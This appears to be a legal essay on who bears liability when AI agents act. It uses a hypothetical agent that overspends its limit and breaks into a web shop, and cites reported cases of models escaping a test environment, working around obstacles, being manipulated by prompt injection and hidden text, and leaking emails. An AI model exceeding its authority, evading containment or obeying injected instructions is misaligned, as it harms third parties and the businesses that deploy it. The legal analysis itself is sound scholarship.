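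Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. When a company makes someone its purchasing manager, suppliers can rely on her orders even if the company has privately told her to spend no more than €10,000. The supplier's belief must be reasonable, and it must come from something the company said or did, not just from the agent's own claim to have authority.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the assistant buys a van without asking, and the café owner finds out but keeps it, she has ratified the purchase. She has to accept the whole deal or none of it.

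If there is no authority and no ratification, the principal owes nothing under the contract. The supplier can usually claim against the agent instead, because someone who acts for another implicitly promises that he has authority to do so. The agent may also owe the principal money. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent with a limit of $100 spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50 himself.

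### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot consent. According to the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, and if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other tool.

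Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches a similar conclusion after comparing American, British and Australian law, according to the abstract of his article reproduced in *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (Solum, 2026). He regards "AI agent" as a technological label, not a legally accurate one.

At common law, even a child too young to make most contracts of his own can bind a principal. The requirement of consent still matters, because a human agent who consents also takes on duties, above all a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a buyer who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would be liable to the buyer. The AI agent owes no duties, so the buyer needs a claim against the company, and may never learn that the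 cheaper offer existed.

In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the same two scholars argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents (Desai and Riedl, 2026). They use it instead as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Agency law controls people partly through the threat of having to pay, which doesn't work on software. They would rather rely on the interfaces that connect an AI agent to other systems, since these can restrict its actions. This is sensible advice for the wholesaler, but it doesn't help a court decide what to do about an order that has already gone out.

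### Tool or quasi-agent?

Courts have two ways of attributing an AI agent's order to the business that deployed it.

Courts can treat the AI agent as a means of communication, like a telephone, so that whatever it sends is the deployer's own statement. This tool approach is much older than AI agents. In *Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal treated a car park's automatic ticket machine as making the owner's offer to each driver. A year later, in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that had lapsed before an accident, because the company's computer had reinstated it retroactively. The court reasoned that a computer only follows the directions of the people who program it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in a 2012 case about an online flight booking, attributing the statement to the person who uses the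 computer rather than to the computer.

Alternatively, courts can apply agency rules by analogy, an approach the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White defended in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Courts then treat the deployer as a principal and the AI agent as having only the authority the deployer has allowed. This doesn't require the AI agent to be a legal person.

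For an ordinary order within the limit, the two approaches lead to the same result. They differ when the output is unexpected. Under the tool approach, the order binds the wholesaler however strange it is, unless the wholesaler can rely on the general law of mistake. In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins accidentally quoted a price per pound instead of per skin. The English court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised the seller had made a mistake.

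Under the agency approach, the wholesaler's private limit matters from the start because it means the AI agent had no actual authority to spend €60,000. The supplier therefore has to show that the wholesaler's conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent had that authority. The supplier normally has to prove authority, whereas under the tool approach the wholesaler has to prove its mistake.

Chopra and White thought the agency approach shared the risk more fairly, because the other party is sometimes better placed to prevent the loss. For example, a supplier that receives an order for a hundred times the usual quantity can call the buyer to check. But the approach could also leave an innocent supplier with no contract and nobody to claim against, which is a serious weakness. The supplier could sue a human agent who had no authority of any kind, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be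 a defendant.

The tool approach avoids this gap and gives the deployer a good reason to set a hard spending limit. Its weakness is the reasoning in *Bockhorst*. Nobody directs each step of an AI agent's work, so calling a surprising order the wholesaler's own statement is something of a fiction. The better justification is that the wholesaler chose to trade through the AI agent and can limit what it does, while the supplier sees only the order.

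### American statutes on electronic agents

Legislatures first dealt with a simpler worry, that a contract might be invalid because no human had looked at it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has enacted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. An electronic agent is, roughly, any program that can start or answer a transaction without human review. The official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it. They also note that electronic agents might one day act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition.

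The Act's rule on errors mainly protects people who deal with machines. An individual who types 100 instead of 10 on a website can undo the mistake if the site gave no chance to correct it and certain other conditions are met. A wholesaler whose own AI agent orders too much cannot use this rule to undo the order.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a very similar definition, which the law firm Baker McKenzie considers broad enough for modern AI agents. Under the Act, a contract doesn't lose its validity just because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, and Baker McKenzie points out that the condition leaves courts room to decide. Courts therefore still have to choose between the two approaches.

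### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws that states can copy into their own legislation. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, with AI systems in mind. UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems in its guide to the text as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

Article 7 sets out how to attribute an automated system's actions. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the purchasing case, this points to the wholesaler, not the developer. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

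Article 8 then softens the result. The other party to the contract cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are both met:

- the party behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It could therefore apply when a dishonest seller uses prompt injection. A prank from December 2023 illustrates the second condition. A visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. He obviously knew that the dealer did not expect the chatbot to do this.

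The first condition could be hard for deployers to meet. After the incidents of 2026, a supplier could argue that any business should expect its AI agent to exceed a limit sometimes. The wholesaler would reply that it could not have expected this order, at six times the limit. As with the dog that bites, the outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the behaviour. If the court describes it broadly, Article 8 protects the wholesaler less than agency law does. Under agency law, a supplier that knows about the limit cannot rely on apparent authority, however predictable the overspending was. The Model Law leaves other rules on mistake and agency in place, so the wholesaler could still rely on those.

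Article 8 is also optional. During the drafting, some thought a separate rule was unnecessary, or even undesirable if it disturbed existing contract law. The article does not specify who must prove the two conditions.

It is unclear whether any state has adopted the Model Law. A status report by UNCITRAL (2025) lists no enactments for 2024, and an overview dated 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for the Model Law, so it doesn't show whether any state has adopted it. In a related law, *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, the Parliament of Mauritius confirmed that automated systems can make valid contracts with people and with each other. The Act has no counterpart to the Model Law's Articles 7 and 8, so it does not determine who bears the risk of an unexpected order.

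More states may follow. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth has prepared its own text to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. Businesses can act without waiting for legislation, because the parties' agreement overrides both articles. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that companies could use, although the European Law Institute had not approved them when the May 2026 draft came out.

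### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on what a company's AI says concerns an Air Canada chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the refund in time. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

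In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

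The airline's argument was even weaker than it sounds, because it would also have freed companies from liability for what their human staff say. But the ruling is a weak basis for a rule about AI agents. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially.

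The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money by. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. People often describe this as a contract case. Riedl and Desai, for instance, write that the chatbot authorised a lower fare, but the tribunal did not hold Air Canada to a promise. It did not have to decide what happens if a company takes every reasonable precaution and its chatbot still promises a discount.

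### Few rulings on AI agents so far

Baker McKenzie found in 2026 that few American rulings mention AI agents explicitly. One reason may be that many losses have been too small to sue over. Riedl and Desai cite a journalist whose AI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Companies may also prefer to keep their customers happy. Riedl and Desai mention an entrepreneur whose software quoted the wrong prices and who honoured them.

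In an early American case, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser agent shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. A federal district court provisionally ordered the agent off the site, because a customer's permission did not necessarily give it the right to enter password-protected pages. When Baker McKenzie wrote about the order, it was on hold during an appeal. If the appeal court upholds this reasoning, a user can authorise an AI agent to buy something but cannot force the shop to deal with it.

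### The €60,000 order

If the supplier did not know about the limit, the wholesaler almost certainly owes the full €60,000. Under the tool approach, the order is the wholesaler's own. Under the agency approach, the wholesaler created apparent authority by giving the AI agent an account and a means of payment, and perhaps by paying for earlier orders without complaint. The wholesaler might not have to pay if the order was so odd that any supplier would have checked it, such as a small bakery wholesaler ordering €60,000 worth of tyres.

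The wholesaler therefore bears the €50,000 excess, less whatever it gets for the surplus goods. It could have claimed the difference from a human buyer, at least in theory, but here it has only its contract claim against the AI agent's vendor.

German law also lets a business cancel a contract if a mistake distorted its statement, but the business must then compensate the other side for relying on the deal. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let a seller cancel after a software error had changed a laptop's price from €2,650 to €245. A person had chosen the right price in that case, and the software garbled it. The wholesaler would find it harder to cancel, because its AI agent chose the quantity itself and the order showed that quantity correctly.

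If the supplier knew about the limit, it normally has to bear the excess. It could not reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority to spend €60,000, and under the tool approach it knew that the wholesaler did not mean to place such an order. The whole order may then not bind the wholesaler, or the court may hold the wholesaler to €10,000 worth of goods if the order is easy to divide. Only Article 8 might lead to a different result, if a court thinks the wholesaler should have foreseen the overspending.

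Proving what the supplier knew could be difficult. The AI agent might have mentioned its budget in a message that only the supplier's sales software processed. The court would then have to decide whether a company knows what its software has received. Singapore's courts faced a related problem about knowledge and trading programs in *Quoine v. B2C2*.

The wholesaler can lose its defence by ratifying the order, even if the supplier knew about the mistake. If the wholesaler discovers the mistake and sells the goods anyway, it accepts the entire order, including the €50,000 it never meant to spend. It should reject the order as soon as it finds out, without opening the boxes.

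## Does a business answer for its AI agent's wrongs as it would for an employee's?

The web shop in the purchasing case never made a contract with the wholesaler, so the rules on authority cannot help it recover its €300,000. It needs a claim in tort, and a negligence claim fails if the wholesaler took reasonable care. If a human buyer employed by the wholesaler had broken into the shop's systems while comparing prices, the shop could rely on vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. Several scholars and an EU expert group have proposed applying this rule, or something close to it, to AI agents.

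### Relationship, wrong and link

A claimant has to show a relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer, a wrong, and a sufficient link between the two.

Employment is the standard relationship that makes a business answer for someone else's wrongs. A business does not normally answer for an independent contractor, such as a self-employed plumber, who decides how to do the work and runs the risks of his own business. Courts look at how the arrangement works in practice, whatever the parties call it in the contract.

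The employee must also have committed a wrong. If a courier hits a cyclist without being careless, neither the courier nor his employer owes anything under this rule. If he is careless, both are liable, although victims usually sue the employer because it has more money.

Finally, the wrong must be sufficiently related to the job. English courts ask whether it was so closely connected with the authorised work that they can fairly treat it as part of the employment. American courts ask whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A courier who runs someone over during a delivery is within the scope, but he probably isn't if the accident happens on a Sunday when he has borrowed the van to move a friend's sofa.

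### Why a ban does not protect the employer

In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had given its drivers printed cards forbidding them to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the path of a rival bus and overturned it. The company was still liable because he was doing his job, driving the bus and winning passengers, even though he did it in a way the company had prohibited. Otherwise, any employer could avoid liability by issuing a ban.

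Employers are usually not liable for a wrong an employee commits for his own purposes. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online. His job had given him access to the data, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was carrying out a personal vendetta.

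Some American courts give less weight to an employee's motive. In *Bushey v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor was returning from shore leave to his Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. For no obvious reason, he turned some wheels on the dock wall, which let in water and partly sank the dock. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the appeals court held the government liable because sailors had to cross the dock to reach the ship, and damage by one of them was a risk of having a crew there. The court did not require anyone to have foreseen the particular act.

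These cases explain the rule's appeal for AI agents. A deployer that writes "spend at most €10,000" or "do not log in anywhere" in a prompt is in much the same position as the bus company with its cards. Under vicarious liability, the instruction would not protect the deployer if the agent ignored it in the course of its task, and the victim would not have to show that the deployer could have predicted the act.

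### The case for extending the rule

In a 2020 article, the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed treating AI systems as agents by analogy with *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the American name for this form of liability. The people or companies behind a system would be its principals and would be liable for the harm it does, even if they were not at fault. The system would not need legal personality, because the analogy is used only to identify who must pay.

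Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, argue that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old way of working. Vicarious liability currently breaks this principle, because software cannot commit a tort, so victims lose their claims as software replaces employees. They therefore propose legislation to create a form of vicarious liability for AI.

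Suppose a human buyer and an AI agent each have a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a €300,000 loss through a wrong that the business could not reasonably have prevented. The human buyer adds €300 a year to the business's expected costs, while the AI agent adds nothing because the victims bear the loss. The business therefore has a reason to replace the buyer with the AI agent even if the agent is no better at the job.

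This is the strongest argument for the extension, and it does not depend on treating AI agents as workers. It is weaker for tasks that no employee ever did, such as checking ten thousand suppliers' prices every hour, because there is no earlier level of protection to preserve. Lior's analogy would cover those tasks too.

### The Expert Group's rule on autonomous helpers

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent lawyers. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), recommends that a business that uses an autonomous system as it would use a human helper should be liable for the system to the same extent as for the helper. The group calls this functional equivalence. In its example, a hospital takes every possible precaution with a surgical robot, but the robot malfunctions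 in a way nobody could have foreseen and harms a patient. The group thinks the hospital should still be liable.

The recommendation leaves each country's own rule in place, and these rules differ widely. In Germany, an employer avoids this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. In Austria, an employer is generally liable to strangers only if the helper was unfit for the task or the employer knew the helper was dangerous. In Poland, an employer is strictly liable for a subordinate's culpable conduct. A person harmed by the same AI agent could therefore win damages in Poland but not in Austria. The group accepts this because it aims to stop businesses from escaping liability by replacing people with machines.

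Most countries require the helper to have done something wrong, so a court needs a standard for judging the machine. (Whether software can commit a wrong at all is a separate problem.) The experts reached no final conclusion on the standard, but they found it most convincing to compare the system with a human helper at first, and then with similar technology on the market once such systems prevent harm better than humans do.

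If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, the comparison with the surgeon is easy. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would have made, the court should ask whether the hospital ought to have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine.

That second comparison undermines the recommendation. Whether the hospital should have bought a better machine is a question about the hospital's own care, so a rule meant to apply regardless of fault becomes fault liability again once the machines are good enough. The group chose this approach because it did not want to discourage hospitals from using machines that are safer than people. But if a careful hospital uses a fairly good robot, an injured patient could get nothing, even where a careless surgeon would have had to compensate them for the same injury.

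The benchmark also works better for a cut, which a court can measure, than for a break-in. A purchasing agent may make fewer mistakes than human buyers overall and still do something that almost no human buyer would do. A court might excuse that act if it looked at the agent's overall record, but would not if it looked at the act itself. A human employee cannot excuse a burglary by pointing to years of accurate bookkeeping, so it seems better to judge the agent by the particular act too.

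### Can a deployer discipline an AI agent?

Vicarious liability is partly meant to prevent harm. An employer that has to pay for its employees' wrongs has a reason to train them, watch them, reward good work and dismiss people who take risks. These measures only prevent harm if employees respond to them.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies how to get someone with better information to act in your interest. He finds that the usual methods of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with AI agents, because AI agents make decisions that people cannot interpret and act at a speed and scale that no supervisor can follow. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't specify which methods are allowed or when the AI agent should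 stop and ask.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that making an AI agent liable would not change its behaviour, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

That is a good argument against suing AI agents, but it does not defeat vicarious liability, under which the business pays. A deployer cannot threaten its AI agent with dismissal, but it can restrict the agent's access, buy a different one or decide not to use one. Even if none of this works, liability makes the deployer count the expected losses as a cost of doing business. Kolt includes liability among his principles for governing AI agents, together with inclusivity and visibility.

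Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about control. They would restrict AI agents through the interfaces that connect them to other systems. They think this may restrain an AI agent more firmly than the law restrains a human one, because a human employee can ignore a rule, while a program cannot make a purchase through an interface that does not offer it. They also suggest that developers can train models to respect people's values, which they think should include an agent's duty of loyalty, and that AI agents can explain their actions so that users can correct or stop them.

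Desai and Riedl are probably right about most everyday mistakes, such as an order for a thousand pizzas. The incidents of 2026 fit their argument less well. OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment, and Claude repeatedly worked around obstacles. An interface only restricts an AI agent that goes through it, and the AI agent in the purchasing case entered the web shop by a route the shop did not offer. Liability and good engineering also complement each other, because a deployer that has to pay for break-ins has more reason to buy the controls that Desai and Riedl recommend.

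### Developers as "shadow principals"

An employee normally has one employer, but several companies shape what an AI agent does. Cheong and colleagues list the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds the agent around it, and the user who writes the prompt. None of them controls the whole system, and the user cannot see or change most of it.

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, extensive and mostly hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. She argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for deciding what part these companies play in a transaction, but she would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

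Courts have faced a simpler version of this problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The hirers told him what to lift, but only the authority could tell him how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the authority liable, although its contract with the hirers said the driver was the hirers' employee. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal accepted that two businesses can both be vicariously liable for the same worker if both had a right to control him.

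A developer resembles the harbour authority because its training largely determines how the AI agent does the task, while the wholesaler tells the agent what to buy. But the wholesaler also decides which systems the agent can reach and whether anyone watches it, so joint liability fits better than a choice between the two. Courts would have to extend these cases to cover AI agents, since the crane driver was a person who could commit a wrong.

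*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, reaches a clearer answer by treating the company that provides the AI agent as the legal agent. Its example is a fictional literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI agents to offer new authors' manuscripts to publishers. The author is the principal, LitAI is the legal agent, and the software has no legal role of its own. LitAI is fully responsible for what the software does.

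This works well for LitAI, which sells a service and runs the AI agent itself. In the purchasing case, the wholesaler uses the AI agent in its own business, so it is both the deployer and the party that benefits. If the wholesaler only rents a program, there may be no separate company acting on its behalf. If it hires a firm to do its purchasing and that firm uses an AI agent, the firm may be an independent contractor, and the wholesaler would not normally answer for the firm's wrongs.

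### Acts outside the job

Cheong and colleagues also object that testing for a link between the wrong and the work makes little sense for software, because courts have developed that test by looking at human failings such as drunkenness, tiredness and personal motives. An AI agent does not get drunk and normally has no grudge like the auditor's. In the earlier version of the paper, they conclude that it would be more natural to treat every deviation as part of the job, which would make the provider fully responsible. In the later version, they drop that conclusion and say only that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

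Treating everything an AI agent does as part of its job would turn vicarious liability into something close to strict liability. That may be a sensible policy, but the comparison with employees cannot justify it, because the law has exceptions that protect employers from liability for some of what their employees do.

Following the reasoning in *Bushey*, a court could keep some limit on liability by asking whether the harm belongs to the risks that come with giving this kind of AI agent this kind of task. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. The method was absurd, but damage to the mail system is plainly a risk of letting software manage email. If the same AI agent had broken into a hospital to get more computing power for some goal of its own, the link with its task would be much weaker. Here too, the result depends on how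 broadly the court describes the risk.

### When someone manipulates the AI agent

A victim who cannot find the person behind a prompt injection will seek compensation from the deployer or the developer instead. McCullagh (2026) finds in *Silicon Agents* that when outsiders hack or otherwise manipulate an AI system, its developers and deployers are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security. Even then, a court may decide that the outsider's crime broke the chain of causation between the developer's or deployer's carelessness and the loss.

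Victims of hacked AI systems cannot easily rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") either. This rule lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse onto a passer-by. It normally requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, and a successful hack suggests that someone else had control. McCullagh concludes that these victims face a gap in the law, and he thinks this is a reason to consider strict liability by statute, compulsory insurance or similar reforms.

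Vicarious liability would fill only part of this gap. If a caller tricks a human employee into handing over customers' bank details, the employer pays if the employee should have noticed the trick. For an AI agent, the comparable test is whether a careful person in its position would have been fooled. Cheong and colleagues report a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing data such as bank account and social security numbers after an outsider called a request urgent. A careful assistant would have checked who was asking, so the owner should be liable. But some attacks work only on software, such as instructions in white text on a white page. A human reader would not have seen them, so comparing the agent with a person gives no clear answer.

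It would be odd to excuse the deployer for that reason, because the weakness exists only because the business uses software, and nobody else likely to be in court could have done anything about it. The case is different if an intruder steals the AI agent's login details and runs it for his own purposes. That is more like stealing the courier's van, and the business should pay only if it failed to secure the login details.

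### *Mobley v. Workday*

The American case that comes closest to agency liability for AI decisions concerns job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He was rejected every time, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

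Federal discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. He therefore argued that Workday was covered either as an employment agency or as the employers' agent, because the statutes define an employer to include its agents. On 12 July 2024 the court dismissed the employment agency claim but let the agent claim proceed, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday.

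*Mobley v. Workday* often comes up in discussions of AI agents, but the alleged agent is Workday, the company, not its software. Mobley wants to hold Workday directly liable as an agent under particular statutes, rather than vicariously liable. The ruling supports the view in *Agents Aren't Agents* that the company providing the system is the real legal agent. It also shows that a vendor can take on legal duties by doing legally regulated work for its customers. It does not imply that a vendor is liable when its AI agent damages a stranger's property, since general tort law has no definition like the one in those statutes.

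On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging liability for AI-driven hiring tools*. Other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's platform rejected can join it. Workday has argued that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from rules that are neutral on paper but disadvantage older people. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

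In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. FMG, another law firm, explains that the surviving claims include an allegation that the software may use gaps in someone's employment history as a stand-in for disability. These rulings only allow the claims to proceed, and Mobley still has to prove that Workday was an agent and that its software discriminated.

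### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, limit the statement to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts, but Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that judges have often cited the group's earlier statements.

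According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI tools under current law because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot itself be liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly. This could matter a lot in practice, because someone at the company usually chose the AI agent's settings or ignored its warnings.

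The final statement also discusses non-delegable duties, which the draft had left out. These are duties of care that someone cannot pass on to others, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. A hospital that uses a faulty AI diagnostic tool would probably be liable to an injured patient even if it used the tool carefully. It could not defend itself by blaming the developer, although it could ask the developer to contribute to the damages (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026, *New tech old law part 2*). For such patients, English law already comes close to the Expert Group's answer in the surgical robot example. But non-delegable duties are rare, and most depend on an existing relationship with a vulnerable person, so a business does not owe one to every website its AI agent visits.

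### The web shop's €300,000

Under English law as the Taskforce describes it, the shop cannot hold the wholesaler vicariously liable for the AI agent. It could instead claim that a person at the wholesaler was negligent. If the wholesaler's IT manager gave the AI agent unrestricted access to the internet and switched off its safety warnings, the manager may have been negligent, and the wholesaler would answer for him as his employer. If everyone at the wholesaler took reasonable care, this claim fails.

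The result changes if the law treats the AI agent like an employee. The agent worked in the wholesaler's business, on the wholesaler's instructions, so the relationship is close enough to employment. It also clearly did wrong by the standard for a human buyer, who would be liable to the shop for entering its computer systems without permission and destroying its records.

The intrusion probably fell within the AI agent's task as well. The wholesaler had asked it to buy stock, which includes checking prices, and it broke in while doing that. Like the bus driver in *Limpus*, it used an unlawful method to do its job. The wholesaler could reply that destroying records does not help to find a price. That argument would be stronger if a human buyer had deleted the records out of spite. Here the damage appears to be a by-product of the search. Under the reasoning in *Bushey*, it would be enough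 that sending such AI agents onto other companies' websites creates a risk of unauthorised access, which is hard to deny after the incidents of 2026.

The wholesaler would then owe the €300,000 in a country with a strict rule, such as Poland. In Germany it could avoid liability by proving that it had chosen and supervised the AI agent carefully. In Austria the shop would have to show that the AI agent was unfit for the task, or that the wholesaler knew it was dangerous. Extending vicarious liability would help the shop much less in Germany and Austria.

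The developer also has a strong connection to this loss. The wholesaler wanted cheap stock and had no use for a break-in, whereas the developer trained the model and was best placed to discover that it works around obstacles. If the courts applied the cases on lent workers, they could hold both companies liable to the shop and divide the loss between them afterwards. This would particularly help the shop, which, as a company, cannot claim from the developer under the Product Liability Directive.

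If only one business, the wholesaler or the developer, has to answer to the shop, it should be the wholesaler. The shop can probably trace the AI agent to the business that was using it, but may not know whose model it runs on. The wholesaler also chose to use the agent and expected to profit from it. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, although a clause limiting the developer's liability may leave it with most of the loss.

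## Can the law find fault or intent when a machine made the choice?

The web shop can recover its €300,000 from a wholesaler that took reasonable care only if a court finds that the AI agent itself did something wrong. This is easiest for negligence, which is judged by conduct. A driver is negligent if he drives less carefully than a reasonable person would, whatever he was thinking. Hacking and fraud are harder because they depend on what the wrongdoer knew. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone who gets into a computer system commits an offence only if he means to get in and knows that he has no permission. A false statement is fraud only if the speaker knows it is false or does not care whether it is true.

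Nobody at the wholesaler knew about the break-in, and the law does not treat software as able to know anything. A manager who had told the AI agent to break in would be as guilty as if he had done it himself, but no manager gave that instruction.

Companies have no minds either, so courts treat what certain employees know as the company's knowledge. They disagree about what to do when each person knew only some of the facts. In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), an estate agent praised a bungalow without knowing that its foundations kept failing, and the owner, who did know, didn't know what the agent was telling buyers. Neither was dishonest, and the English judges refused to find dishonesty by combining what one knew with what the other said. But in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Both approaches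 depend on what people knew, so neither helps if no human knew any of the relevant facts.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*

The best-known judgment on what someone "knew" when only their software was acting comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. After it changed some passwords in April 2017, its own trading program stopped receiving prices from other exchanges, and few orders were left on Quoine's exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the market was nearly empty. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold at roughly 250 times that price and received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

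Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A court can set aside a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it, but here no human had known about the trades until they were over. Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) therefore looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. He had mainly wanted to protect his firm against unexpected events, so they upheld the contracts. The majority also thought that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades.

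Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented and would have let Quoine undo the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would clearly have thought that something had gone wrong, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown".

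### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The trial judge had compared such programs to a kitchen blender, and left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* casts doubt on whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for machine learning. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* also distinguishes deterministic programs from those whose output can vary.

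Whether a system is deterministic probably shouldn't decide whether courts look to its programmer's state of mind. Developers can make many AI models give the same answer to the same input every time, but nobody wrote the rule that produces the answer. Boonen chose his price of 10 bitcoin, whereas no engineer decided that an AI agent should break into web shops. If courts looked only at what engineers had in mind during training, they would hardly ever find that a business using an AI agent "knew" anything.

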